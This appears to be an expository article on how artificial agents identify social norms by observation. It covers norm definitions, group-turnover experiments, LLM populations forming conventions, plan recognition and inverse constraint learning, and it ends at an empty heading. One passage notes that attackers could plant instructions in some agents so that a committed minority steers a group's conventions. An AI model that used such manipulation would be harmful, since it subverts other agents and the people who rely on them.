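# How artificial agents learn a society's norms by observing its members, and why fixing the norms in advance fails newcomers

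## What a newcomer to a society has to learn

Norm identification is the task of working out from observation which norms are in force in a society. A norm is a rule that members expect one another to follow. They may sanction a breach, which means responding to it in some observable way, such as with a scolding or a fine. People identify norms whenever they start a job or move abroad. Artificial agents, the robots and programs that perceive their surroundings and act on their own, face the same task when they work among people or among agents that somebody else built. *Norm Mining, Identification, and Detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of this task. The literature is not easy to search because, as *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) points out, the task is also called norm learning, norm recognition and norm detection.

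Learning a society's norms is hard because newcomers have to work out how to behave from mixed evidence, and sensible people can draw different conclusions from it. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle describe a person visiting a library for the first time. Most people are reading or studying. Some whisper to each other, and others talk loudly despite a sign that forbids talking. People borrow books at the checkout desk, then pass a second sign that reminds them to check out. A child runs briefly alongside the stacks, then sits down next to an adult. After several observations, one visitor may conclude that the library prohibits talking, while another may conclude that it permits talking because a group was chatting at the counter.

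### Norms and their neighbours

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and enough demand it of each other. The two conditions match an older distinction in social psychology between descriptive norms, which are what members commonly do, and injunctive norms, which are what they approve or disapprove of. A rule that meets only the first condition describes a regularity in behavior but carries no obligation.

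Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. In *NormGym*, a test in which a program joins a simulated community with a hidden rule, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a norm as a classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out because a community might uphold a norm so well that nobody ever needs to punish a breach. Their definition is safer for a newcomer, who would otherwise assume that no rule exists when nobody is scolded.

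The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of people's expectations. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book on social norms, a rule counts as a social norm if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. She builds on David Lewis, who wrote on convention in 1969, and on Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who in 1977 made one of the first attempts to explain norms as the outcome of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* groups the three together as accounts in which norms and conventions grow out of people's dealings with one another and last because everyone's expectations keep coming true. If that is right, a norm is partly a fact about what members believe, which a newcomer cannot observe directly.

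A convention is a regularity that each member follows because the others do, where another regularity would have served as well. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, gives the example of placing the fork on the left of the plate. She explains Lewis's idea that conventions solve coordination problems, in which everybody wants to match the others and hardly cares which option they all choose. In the library, the end of the desk at which the queue starts would be a convention. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules that restrain people from pursuing a private gain. Silence in the library is such a rule, because a reader with news for a friend would gain by talking while everyone else kept quiet. Driving on a particular side of the road is a convention, since either side would do, yet people say that a driver *ought* to keep to it. Bicchieri reads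 this "ought" as prudent advice for staying alive. But drivers also demand it of each other and the police fine offenders, so it is also a norm by the definition of Malle and colleagues, and a newcomer can safely treat it as both.

A newcomer has to distinguish norms from collective habits such as brushing teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. This is difficult when a norm forbids something, such as staring at strangers in the street, because if everyone obeys, there is nothing to see. *The Rules We Live By* argues that an observer cannot tell such an absence from any other without finding out what people believe and expect. For example, people in a library may not be eating because food is banned, or because it is ten in the morning and they aren't hungry. Bicchieri also notes an ingrained tendency to move from what people do to what they ought to do,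 so a habit may gradually become a norm without changing on any particular date.

Physical constraints look easy to tell apart from norms. The visitor cannot walk through a bookcase but can walk behind the desk, so only walking behind the desk could be a breach. In Li and colleagues' test, walls block movement, whereas a step that violates the hidden norm is possible but draws a public sanction afterwards. It is harder to tell whether people avoid an action because a norm forbids it or because it is inconvenient. For example, everybody takes the lift to the tenth floor although there are stairs. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) does not call this a norm, because every action short of the most rewarding one would then count as prohibited. Malle and colleagues make the same point about walking upright, which suits human anatomy and needs no rule.

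A newcomer also has to tell personal preferences from norms. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but people do demand that others queue for coffee. Malle and colleagues suggest two clues for telling required behaviour from wanted behaviour, and illustrate them with an ice-cream stand at the beach. People wait in line in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many ways, and this uniformity hints that queueing is a norm. They also wait even though each would rather order at once. Neither clue reveals what people privately think of the rule, and a norm can exist even when most people privately reject it. In Bicchieri's example, most women in a community dislike wearing a veil and do not think that anyone ought to, but they all wear one because each believes that the others think they should. An observer who knew everyone's private wishes would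 wrongly conclude that there was no norm, and the mistake would show when somebody first went without a veil.

### One silence, three explanations

The visitor needs to learn each act's deontic status, which is whether the act is obligatory, forbidden or optional in a given context. An act is optional if a member may equally well do it or not. "Optional" is narrower than "permitted" in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, where every act that is not forbidden counts as permitted, including obligatory ones. Forbidding an act is the same as making it obligatory not to do it. The same act can have a different status in another context. In the library, talking may be forbidden among the shelves and optional at the desk, and Sarathy and colleagues remark that in a bar it may even be obligatory.

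Suppose a visitor enters a reading room where forty people sit in silence. Silence may be required, so that others would disapprove of anyone who spoke. It may be only a descriptive norm, meaning that people are usually silent there but nobody would mind a remark. Or the forty may be strangers with books who have nothing to say to one another. All three explanations predict exactly what the visitor sees, so watching another hour of the same silence would not help the visitor choose between them.

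A newcomer needs a different kind of observation to tell these explanations apart. If two friends come in deep in conversation and stop talking at the door, they had something to say, which counts against the third explanation. If a telephone rings, its owner answers, and people turn and frown, that favours the first explanation over the second. By Malle and colleagues' definition, the forty strangers are not complying with a norm at all if they are silent only because they have nothing to talk about. Compliance requires a member to know that others follow the rule and demand it, and to follow it for that reason.

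Conversely, a norm can shape conduct even when nobody ever sees anyone obey it. *The Rules We Live By* cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. They repaired leaking roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would later have to return, and hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone with a claim on the catch. A newcomer who counted acts of sharing would have found few, but could have seen evidence of the norm in the trouble people took to avoid situations where it applied.

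### Norm identification as a task

The observer sees where members are, what they do and how others respond, but cannot see the norm itself. Oren and Meneguzzi add that in an open society, one that agents may join or leave at any time, a new agent often gets little or no help from its designer or from the other agents, with whom it may not share a vocabulary.

*NormGym* turns this task into a test on a grid, where six to ten agents, including the newcomer, go about their business in a café, a clothing store or a similar place. The newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It sees every agent's position, group and action, and a red cross marks any agent that has just broken the hidden norm. That norm is one of 50 that Li and colleagues made arbitrary, such as a ban on a marked zone or a queue that has to bend in a certain way, so that a program cannot succeed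 by remembering how people behave in cafés. After 200 steps, the newcomer can no longer revise its belief about the norm. It then has to act on that belief from new starting positions, both in the same place and in one it has never seen. The shortest route always breaks the norm, and the newcomer succeeds if it completes both errands without a single violation.

This standard is demanding, and it combines knowing the norms with acting on them. An agent may know a norm and still break it through poor planning. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016), a mathematical treatment of societies whose norms change, sets a standard only for knowledge and assumes that an agent that has learned the norms will act on them. It defines two grades of success. In the stronger grade, the newcomer will eventually recognise the current norms however it behaves. In the weaker grade, it can recognise them only if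 it chooses its moves cleverly. A library may be a society of the weaker grade, where a visitor who never leaves the armchair by the door will not find out about the desk.

Alcaraz sorts the methods that rely on agents by whether the newcomer watches, tries things out or asks. Watching is comparatively safe, but the newcomer can miss a prohibition that everyone respects. An agent that learns by trying things out commits several violations before it learns the norm. Asking is also safe, but it is the hardest of the three methods to build.

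A source is anything that supplies evidence about a norm, and the library has four kinds: people's conduct, the sanctions they impose, the statements they make and the signs on the wall. Conduct shows what people do but reveals little about what they refrain from doing. Sanctions reveal prohibitions when somebody breaks one, but Malle and colleagues observe that people are rarely praised for meeting ordinary obligations, such as standing in line. Statements can convey both how common a practice is and how strongly people insist on it, but they are scarce. Signs are scarce too, and the one in this library contradicts half of what the visitor hears.

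Part of that contradiction may be only apparent, because members differ:

- **Goals.** A student sits still and a borrower walks to the desk, under the same norms.
- **Reliability.** A running child is a poorer guide to the rules than a librarian. Sarathy and colleagues expect a learner to take account of age, appearance and apparent expertise.
- **Role.** Malle and colleagues imagine an agent that watches a classroom without knowing that teachers and pupils have different duties. It would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules.
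- **The norms they hold.** The loud talkers may regard the library as a meeting place. Alcaraz lists it as an open problem how an observer with only one agent to watch could tell that agent's personal norm from the norm of its group.

### Six requirements for norm competence

Malle and colleagues ask what an agent must have inside it to count as knowing a norm, rather than just behaving like those around it. They derive six requirements from what psychologists know about people.

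The agent must first distinguish obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and connect each to its planning. An obligation gives it a new goal, a permission lets it keep a goal it already has, and a prohibition stops it from pursuing one. Checking every possible plan against every known prohibition would overwhelm any computer, so one proposal is for the agent to plan mainly from its obligations in the current context and ask somebody when a goal matches none of them.

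A newcomer must also recognise which context it is in. In one study, people looked at pictures of everyday scenes and listed what one is supposed to do there, and 95% of the norms were listed for only one scene. The figure may overstate how much norms differ between scenes, since someone who looks at a picture of a library will write "be quiet" and not "do not hit anyone", which holds everywhere. Still, an agent that mistakes a boardroom for a library will apply mostly the wrong rules. Malle and colleagues judged in 2019 that artificial agents could not yet recognise the relations between people, roles and places that define a context, though this describes an earlier generation of systems.

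The agent also has to estimate two quantities for each norm. One is prevalence, the share of members who obey it. The other is the strength of the demand, which in English runs from "suggested" to "required" for obligations and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for prohibitions. The two usually rise together, but an agent that used a single number for both could not represent a changing norm that people still insist on while fewer and fewer of them follow it, as may happen.

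The strength of a norm's demand matters most for the fifth requirement, the ability to handle conflicts between norms. Sometimes every available action violates some norm, and the agent has to pick the least serious violation. An agent that merely imitates others learns only which action is best in each situation. It has no norms to compare, so it cannot notice when two norms conflict, let alone explain its choice to a surprised bystander.

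The sixth requirement is that the norms be organised. Malle and colleagues propose a network with widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge, in which one norm activates others that apply in the same place. They call this a plausible hypothesis and admit that little is known about how people store norms, which makes this requirement the least certain of the six.

They doubt that an agent could meet these requirements by observation alone. It would see too few examples to learn rules that vary so much from place to place, find almost no evidence of prohibitions that people obey, and have no sure way to tell norms from desires and habits. They propose that designers give the agent an initial set of legal, moral and social norms for its role and community, which the agent then revises based on instruction, observation, disapproval and advice.

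## Why norms fixed in advance fail a newcomer

Malle and colleagues would give an agent a set of norms at the start and let it revise them. A simpler approach is for the designer to find out what the society requires and forbids and write those rules into the agent, which obeys them from its first day. Such norms are hard-coded, meaning that nothing the agent observes in the society can change them.

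Sarathy (2019), in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*, argues that hard-coding is not enough because norms can evolve as agents enter and leave a society. Vasanth Sarathy, one of the researchers behind the library example, makes the point in a single sentence of a conference abstract and cites a 2011 survey of simulations in support. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

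1. Members join and leave the society.
2. Norms rest on what members do and expect of each other, so a change of members can change the norms.
3. A fixed list does not register the change.
4. Nobody reliably tells the newcomer about it.

If all four hold, the newcomer has to learn the norms for itself.

By definition, members of an open society come and go, and a hard-coded list of norms does not respond to events. How much harm an outdated list does depends on the change. If the library lifts its ban on coffee, an agent with the old list merely goes without. If the library bans telephones, the agent will keep answering calls there even when people frown at it, because their frowns cannot change its list. Two claims need testing, namely that a change of members changes the norms and that nobody tells the newcomer about them.

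In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi list four assumptions that designers of artificial societies make in various combinations: the norms never change after the design stage, every joiner learns the complete set at once, the membership stays the same, and all members know the norms. They hold that agents need a way to identify norms as soon as any one of these assumptions fails. That claim is a little too strong. If members come and go but the norms stay the same and every joiner receives the full set, no one needs to identify norms. Even frequent changes would cause no trouble if every member heard of each new rule immediately. Sarathy's conclusion depends on communication, though his sentence does not mention it.

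*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives five reasons why a newcomer cannot rely on an announcement of the norms. The connection may carry too little data. Some norms may be implicit, followed by members but never stated. The newcomer and the members may lack a shared vocabulary. Someone may deliberately mislead the newcomer. And the norms may change after the announcement. Limited data and the lack of a shared vocabulary are probably smaller problems now than in 2016, at least for agents built on language models, which can read a long rulebook in plain English. Implicit norms, deceit and later changes are as troublesome as they were. The paper presents all five as possibilities and does not estimate how often each occurs.

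### Replacing a group one member at a time

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group's norms survive a change of members. They used the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. Because the light does not move, people have nothing to measure and rely on each other's estimates. MacNeil and Sherif (1976) describe the design in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. In its strongest version, three confederates posing as participants sat with one real participant and reported that the light moved 15 to 16 inches. Groups without confederates settled on about 4 inches. After each series of judgments, a new participant replaced one confederate, so by the fourth "generation" the group consisted entirely of real participants. New participants then continued to replace earlier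 ones in the same way.

Jacobs and Campbell found that estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every condition, although some exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last confederate had left. They had expected the tradition to last undiminished in the strongest conditions. In their explanation, each newcomer guessed somewhat lower than the older members, and the next newcomer took those lower guesses as a guide, so the norm could change without any participant deciding to change it.

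MacNeil and Sherif thought that Jacobs and Campbell had tested the norm in a way it could not pass. Real norms allow some latitude, and natural estimates of the light's movement spread over about 7 inches, but the confederates' estimates had stayed within a single inch. MacNeil and Sherif therefore repeated the experiment with confederates who gave a wider range of estimates, from 9 to 15 inches in one condition and from 15 to 21 inches in another. A third condition had no confederates. Four people called out 30 estimates each, then a newcomer replaced one of them. The groups continued for eight generations after the last confederate had left.

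The imposed norms faded at different speeds. In the first generation without confederates, 93% of the newcomers' estimates fell between 9 and 15 inches. By the fourth generation the share was 70%, and by the eighth it was 25%. For the more extreme range of 15 to 21 inches, the shares were 55%, 5% and zero. In the groups that never had confederates, the median estimate started at 6 inches and then stayed between 4 and 5.5 inches for seven more generations, although all four original members had left by the fifth.

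These results support Sarathy's premise only in part. The norms that confederates had imposed faded as group members were replaced, but the norm that participants had reached by themselves persisted. The evidence is limited, with only two groups in each condition. An estimate of how far a light moves is also at best a descriptive norm, since people don't criticize each other for giving a different estimate.

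A 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan, which MacNeil and Sherif also recount, tested something closer to a rule. Without talking, three people each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters assigned each group an easy procedure or a complicated one and explained it to every newcomer. Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, even though others were just as easy.

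Norms that were arbitrary only in the way that every convention is, such as the easy procedures, survived complete turnover. The norms that decayed were those newcomers had a reason to drop, because they contradicted what the newcomers saw or took effort to follow. MacNeil and Sherif give an example from the US Army, where enlisted men once addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Early in the Second World War, old soldiers passed the custom on to drafted civilians with some success, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still spoke that way. Their counterexample is English spelling, which is awkward but has outlasted many attempts at reform, presumably because a person who abandons it alone will confuse readers or look ignorant.

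Norms may outlast a society's members because newcomers usually adopt the norms they find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo et al., 2024) fits this conjecture, since it defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If precedent is the reason, a society could replace all its members and keep its norms, because each new member would meet the same precedents as the old ones did. A designer's list of norms, if correct at first, might then stay correct for a long time. That stability would depend on other newcomers watching and copying existing members, which an agent with hard-coded norms does not do.

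### Newcomers who refuse to adapt

The participants who joined these groups were mostly willing to go along with the others. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied what happens when some newcomers are not. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and proposed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Players saw only their own pair's choices and did not know the size of the group. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a "committed minority" of confederates who always proposed the same alternative name.

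Whether the new name spread depended on the size of this minority. In the five groups where it made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name in the final round, and those who had tried it earlier went back to the old one. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed made up 21%. In one matched pair of groups, the new name spread only in the group that had one more confederate.

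An influx of new members may therefore have almost no effect until it reaches a threshold, and then change the norm completely. A designer who saw a convention survive an influx of 20% would have no warning that a few percent more could overturn it.

Centola and colleagues caution that the 25% threshold is not universal. Earlier theories and field studies had proposed thresholds from 10% to 40%, and in the team's own model the threshold is lower when people remember fewer past encounters. They also point out that people outside the laboratory have emotional ties to established behaviour, though when they added a bias towards the old convention to the model, the minority had to be only slightly larger. Names for a face are pure conventions, so the players had no reason to defend the old name except that others used it. The experiment also did not include punishment for departing from a norm,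 and members who punish departures might hold out against a larger minority.

### Conventions among artificial agents

Norms can also form among artificial agents without anybody designing them. *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) models a population in which agents repeatedly play a simple game with different partners and learn from the results. It focuses especially on games where several combinations of moves work equally well, as when drivers could all keep left or all keep right. The paper contrasts the norms that emerge with social laws, which somebody has to enforce from above. A designer could get the text of a social law from its author, but a norm that emerges from many separate encounters exists before anyone has written it down. The designer cannot deduce it from the game either, because the other options would have worked just as well.

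*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar experiment with language models. A typical group consisted of 24 copies of the same model. Two copies at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each copy saw a record of its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024 and now superseded. Groups of every model agreed on a single letter, and all but those using the oldest model did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement.

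Testing a single copy beforehand would not have revealed which letter a group would settle on. When Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M with no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 settled on M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how copies reacted to mixed experience. A copy that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. This bias toward M built up as the copies interacted, until the whole group used M.

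The researchers then tested how many committed agents it would take to overturn an established letter:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The spread is much wider than in the human groups, although the Llama 3 figures come from only three runs each and from copies with a shorter memory. The zero is for Llama 3.1, whose groups drifted to M without any committed agents, even though their members remembered nothing but Q. In the other three models, an established letter stayed in place when nobody challenged it. Norms can therefore change while the membership stays the same. Sarathy's sentence does not cover this case, but an agent with a fixed list would miss this change too.

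Critics suggested that the models might only be repeating accounts of such experiments from their training text. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that a model repeating a predetermined letter would not have switched to the one a committed minority used. This is a good answer to the charge that the outcome was predetermined, but the models may still have learned a general habit of matching others from their training text. An agent with that habit would still have to observe the group to know which letter to match.

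To the other members, an agent with hard-coded norms looks like one of Centola and colleagues' confederates, since it does the same thing whatever they do. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) include such non-learners in their simulations in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*. A single non-learner in a large human group would probably just fail to conform. But if a company placed many copies of the same agent in one workplace, the copies could together pass the threshold and replace the local convention with their hard-coded one, without anyone intending it.

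### Alternatives to learning

Publishing a society's norms helps a newcomer, but members may not follow what is published. Oren and Meneguzzi agree that norms can be easy to obtain once somebody has codified them. In Weick and Gilfillan's experiment, however, the experimenters told every newcomer the official procedure, and the groups with complicated procedures still abandoned them. An agent that relied on the instructions would have been using a different procedure from its partners by the fourth generation. Publishing also requires somebody to put the norm into words, and Leibo and colleagues distinguish norms that people can verbalise from norms that they cannot. A newcomer should still read whatever rules exist, since they are often right and easy to consult, but it has to check them against what members do, as the library visitor does with the sign that forbids talking.

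Designers could instead send the agent a new list whenever the norms change, but their staff would then have to notice each change in the agent's place. The staff are worse placed to do this because, unlike the agent, they aren't there to observe people directly. A company with agents in a thousand workplaces would have to keep watch on each one and respond quickly, given how suddenly conventions changed in Centola and colleagues' groups. Updates work well for rules that an authority announces before they take effect, such as a new speed limit, but do little for customs that shift without an announcement.

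Language models pose a more serious challenge. Their training text describes far more norms than any designer could write down, so an agent built on one may seem to know the norms already. How much this helps depends on how widely a norm applies. Leibo and colleagues note that a convention's scope can range from a pair of friends to global culture. Plenty of text describes how people behave in libraries, but there may be none about a custom in one office. Knowledge from training also goes out of date, much as a hand-written list does, and stays that way until someone retrains the model.

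In the letter experiment, no model could have learned from its training text which of ten letters its group would adopt, and Llama 3.1 left an established convention because of a bias that had not shown in its first choice. But the models usually picked up the group's letter from a record of just five encounters, with no further training. A language model therefore gives a newcomer good first guesses and some ability to learn, but the newcomer still has to learn the group's norms. In 2025 Ashery and colleagues judged that AI agents struggled to represent multiple cultures and evolving norms, though the studies they cited on this date from 2023 and 2024.

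The remaining objection is that some limits should stay fixed whatever the locals do. An agent that took all its norms from its neighbours would learn to accept bribes in an office where everyone accepts them. An agent that adapts easily is also easy to manipulate. In the experiments with committed minorities, one committed agent among 48 was enough to overturn the weaker convention in groups of Llama 3 agents, and Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could plant instructions in some agents to influence which norms emerge. So designers have good reason to include a few moral axioms that no observation can override.

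Sarathy's argument leaves room for this, since he claims only that hard-coding is not enough. An agent can also know a norm without obeying it. The agent in the corrupt office needs to learn that its colleagues expect it to take bribes, or it will not understand why they resent its refusal. But the list of fixed limits has to be short, because the members may later abandon any local custom that a designer adds to it.

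## Inferring norms from how members pursue their goals

If a society's members avoid an action that would help them reach their goal, a norm may forbid it. For example, people leaving a library all walk around the front of the checkout desk, even though cutting behind it would be shorter and nothing blocks the way. A visitor who notices this may suspect that the public isn't allowed behind the desk, without having seen a sign or heard anyone scolded. The visitor only has to guess where people are going and know how else they could get there.

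A newcomer who learns only from sanctions would miss prohibitions that everyone respects. Observing how members pursue their goals can help identify them. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, which Oren and Meneguzzi first presented at a workshop in 2013, compares what members did with what they could have done and uses their obedience as evidence of a norm.

### From goals to candidate norms

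The method needs a plan library, a store of ways to carry out tasks in which each task breaks down into smaller ones and finally into single actions. Flying from Aberdeen to Paris, for example, breaks down into buying a ticket, getting to the airport and taking the flight, and one can get to the airport by bicycle, car or public transport. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that the observer and the members share this library. For each sequence of actions that it sees, the observer takes four steps:

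1. It recognises the goal. Just as a parser recovers the grammar of a sentence from a string of words, the plan recogniser recovers the tasks behind a string of actions.
2. It generates all the other plans that lead from the same starting point to the same goal.
3. It compares these plans with the one the member carried out. Anything the member did may be obligatory and cannot be forbidden, since the basic method assumes that nobody breaks a norm. Anything that occurs only in the other plans may be forbidden.
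4. It updates two lists. The list of possible obligations starts with everything and loses whatever a member leaves out. The list of possible prohibitions starts empty, gains whatever members pass over, and permanently loses whatever any member does.

After many observations, the lists contain what members always did and what they could have done but never did. Each entry applies to a particular task. A ban on passing through London while travelling, for instance, does not stop anyone from living there.

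One traveller who changes planes in London removes that ban from the list for good, even if the ban exists. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a version that counts the evidence for and against each candidate norm and keeps the norm if the ratio of the two exceeds a threshold. If 95 travellers avoid London and five pass through it, the ratio is 19, and the ban stays on the list for any threshold below that. By setting the threshold, the designer decides how much disobedience it takes for the agent to reject a norm.

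The published pseudocode for this version seems to contain an error. No step adds to the count against an obligation, so anything a member has done once remains a possible obligation. Since the last step deletes every act listed as both a possible obligation and a possible prohibition, a prohibition that somebody broke once would still disappear. Adding the missing count would fix this, but Cranefield and colleagues, who include Oren and Meneguzzi, later judged that this version needs too much memory for any domain of reasonable size.

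### Two routes from a to d

Suppose two roads lead from town a to town d, a 2 km road through b and a 3 km road through c. Twenty travellers go from a to d, and all of them take the road through c.

The observer recognises d as the goal and finds two plans in the library. Every traveller visited c and avoided b, so the method produces two candidate norms for this journey, "c is required" and "b is forbidden". It also lists d as a possible obligation because every traveller ended up there, although d was just their goal.

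Cranefield and colleagues use a similar map to show that a ban on b and a duty to go to c have the same effect. A third explanation is that people dislike b, perhaps because of the smell from a tannery. The method does not consider this because it produces only norms, but a strong enough dislike fits the observations just as well. Under all three explanations, every traveller takes the road through c, so the probability of seeing twenty out of twenty do so is 1. If travellers chose at random, it would be about one in a million. The observations are therefore strong evidence that something keeps people away from b, but they do not show what it is, and observing a thousand more travellers on the same two roads would not help.

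A new 2.5 km road through e would help the observer tell whether c is required. Travellers will switch to the new road if b is forbidden or disliked, but will stay on the road through c if c is required. To tell a ban on b from a dislike of b, the observer needs to watch people with other goals, such as someone with business in b.

As long as there are only two roads, a newcomer can go through c like everyone else without knowing whether c is required or b is forbidden. The difference matters once the newcomer faces a choice it has not seen a member make. If a new road opened through e, an agent that had concluded "b is forbidden" would take it, and would break the norm if c was required.

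### How the method performed

Oren and Meneguzzi give no figures for their method, but they mention an unpublished test on a simulated road network with norms such as a ban on left turns. When all drivers complied, the method identified what was forbidden and what was required. When it had observed only a few journeys, it also produced many false obligations.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the version with thresholds on a random network of 35 places and repeated each test 50 times. Because different norms can require the same behaviour, they scored the learner on the routes it would accept rather than on how it worded the norms. Precision was the share of accepted routes that complied, and recall was the share of compliant routes that the learner accepted. When members almost always complied, precision averaged 60% and recall 11% after one observation. After five observations both were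 zero, and they stayed there up to the twentieth. The same happened at every rate of violation they tried, because the learner had inferred so many norms that it rejected every compliant route.

The likely reason is that a traveller on a large network leaves nearly every possible route unused, and a few journeys cannot show that those routes are permitted. More journeys might eventually show this, but the number of inferred norms fell only from 30 after the first observation to 27 after the twentieth. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the older method, because the hidden norms were of kinds that the newer method was built to express. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but consider the comparison valid because they scored behaviour.

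### Inverse constraint learning

Machine-learning researchers have developed the same idea for robots. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent was pursuing from its behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) instead takes the reward as known and infers what the agent must not do, which is called inverse constraint learning.

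They describe the surroundings as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the results of those actions and the reward for them. A constraint set C contains the combinations of state and action that are ruled out. People are assumed to prefer routes with more reward but not to choose perfectly. The probability of a route is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward, unless the route uses something in C, in which case it is zero. If the observer sees N routes with rewards R₁ to R_N, and none of them conflicts with C, their joint probability is

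P(observed routes | C) = e^(R₁ + … + R_N) / Z(C)^N

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all routes that C leaves open. The numerator does not depend on C, so the best constraint set is the one that makes Z(C) smallest. It rules out the routes people would most probably have taken, without ruling out any that they did take.

In the example with two roads, let the reward be minus the length in kilometres. Without a ban, a traveller would go through b 73% of the time and through c 27% of the time. With a ban on b, every traveller would go through c. A traveller going through c is thus 3.7 times as likely with the ban as without it, and five in a row are about 710 times as likely. But if people disliked going through b as much as walking an extra 10 km, they would choose c 99.9% of the time without any ban, and the same five travellers would be almost no evidence for one.

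The observer therefore has to know both what members want and how much they would mind each alternative if there were no norm. Scobee and Sastry obtained this information by recording how people walked across an empty space before putting an obstacle on the floor. From the paths of 16 volunteers, the program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three squares where there was none. A newcomer to a society has no such baseline, because it cannot watch how the members behaved before they had norms. It could watch similar people elsewhere, but they have norms of their own.

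The formula also has a trivial solution, which is to forbid everything nobody was seen doing. To avoid it, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that explains most, and stop when the next would explain little more. On a simulated grid, the method recovered most of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so nobody would have moved that way even without the ban, and an observer can't infer a norm that doesn't change what people do.

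A constraint in this sense need not be a norm. Scobee and Sastry's examples include both a speed limit and the limited power of a car's engine. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) illustrate their method with two bridges, one of which is on a shorter route but has a lion on it. The learner sees an expert take the longer route and concludes that the bridge on the shorter one should be avoided, without knowing why. That is enough to keep a robot safe, but a newcomer who mistook this constraint for a norm would expect people to disapprove of anyone who crossed that bridge.

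Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network, so that the method also works for continuous movement. The program learns the best behaviour under its current constraints, compares it with the expert's, adjusts the constraints and repeats. They tested the method on a simulated walking robot that had to stay out of an area behind its starting point. They then gave the learned constraints to a robot with a different task and to a copy of the first robot with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as an expert. Constraints learned by two other methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the robots could not do their tasks. One of those methods, adapted from imitation learning, had done equally well on the original robot. Learning constraints that transfer to other tasks matters for newcomers, whose goals often differ from those of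 the members they watch.

Recent work has made the data easier to obtain. Many earlier methods let the learner explore, which could mean breaking the constraints it was trying to learn, or relied on recordings of agents that might break them. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only demonstrations that comply with the constraints. Its program learns from these how actions turn out, then generates slightly different behaviour that would have earned more reward. Because the expert didn't choose that behaviour, the program treats it as a probable violation. In simulations, this recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. The main version still assumes that the reward is known.

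In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty. On the map with two roads, it could ask a member to make a journey for which the candidate norms predict different routes. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, report a method that learns to comply with several constraints of different types at once. These methods help a learner find out what members avoid, but it still has to work out why.

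### Children who infer a norm from a single act

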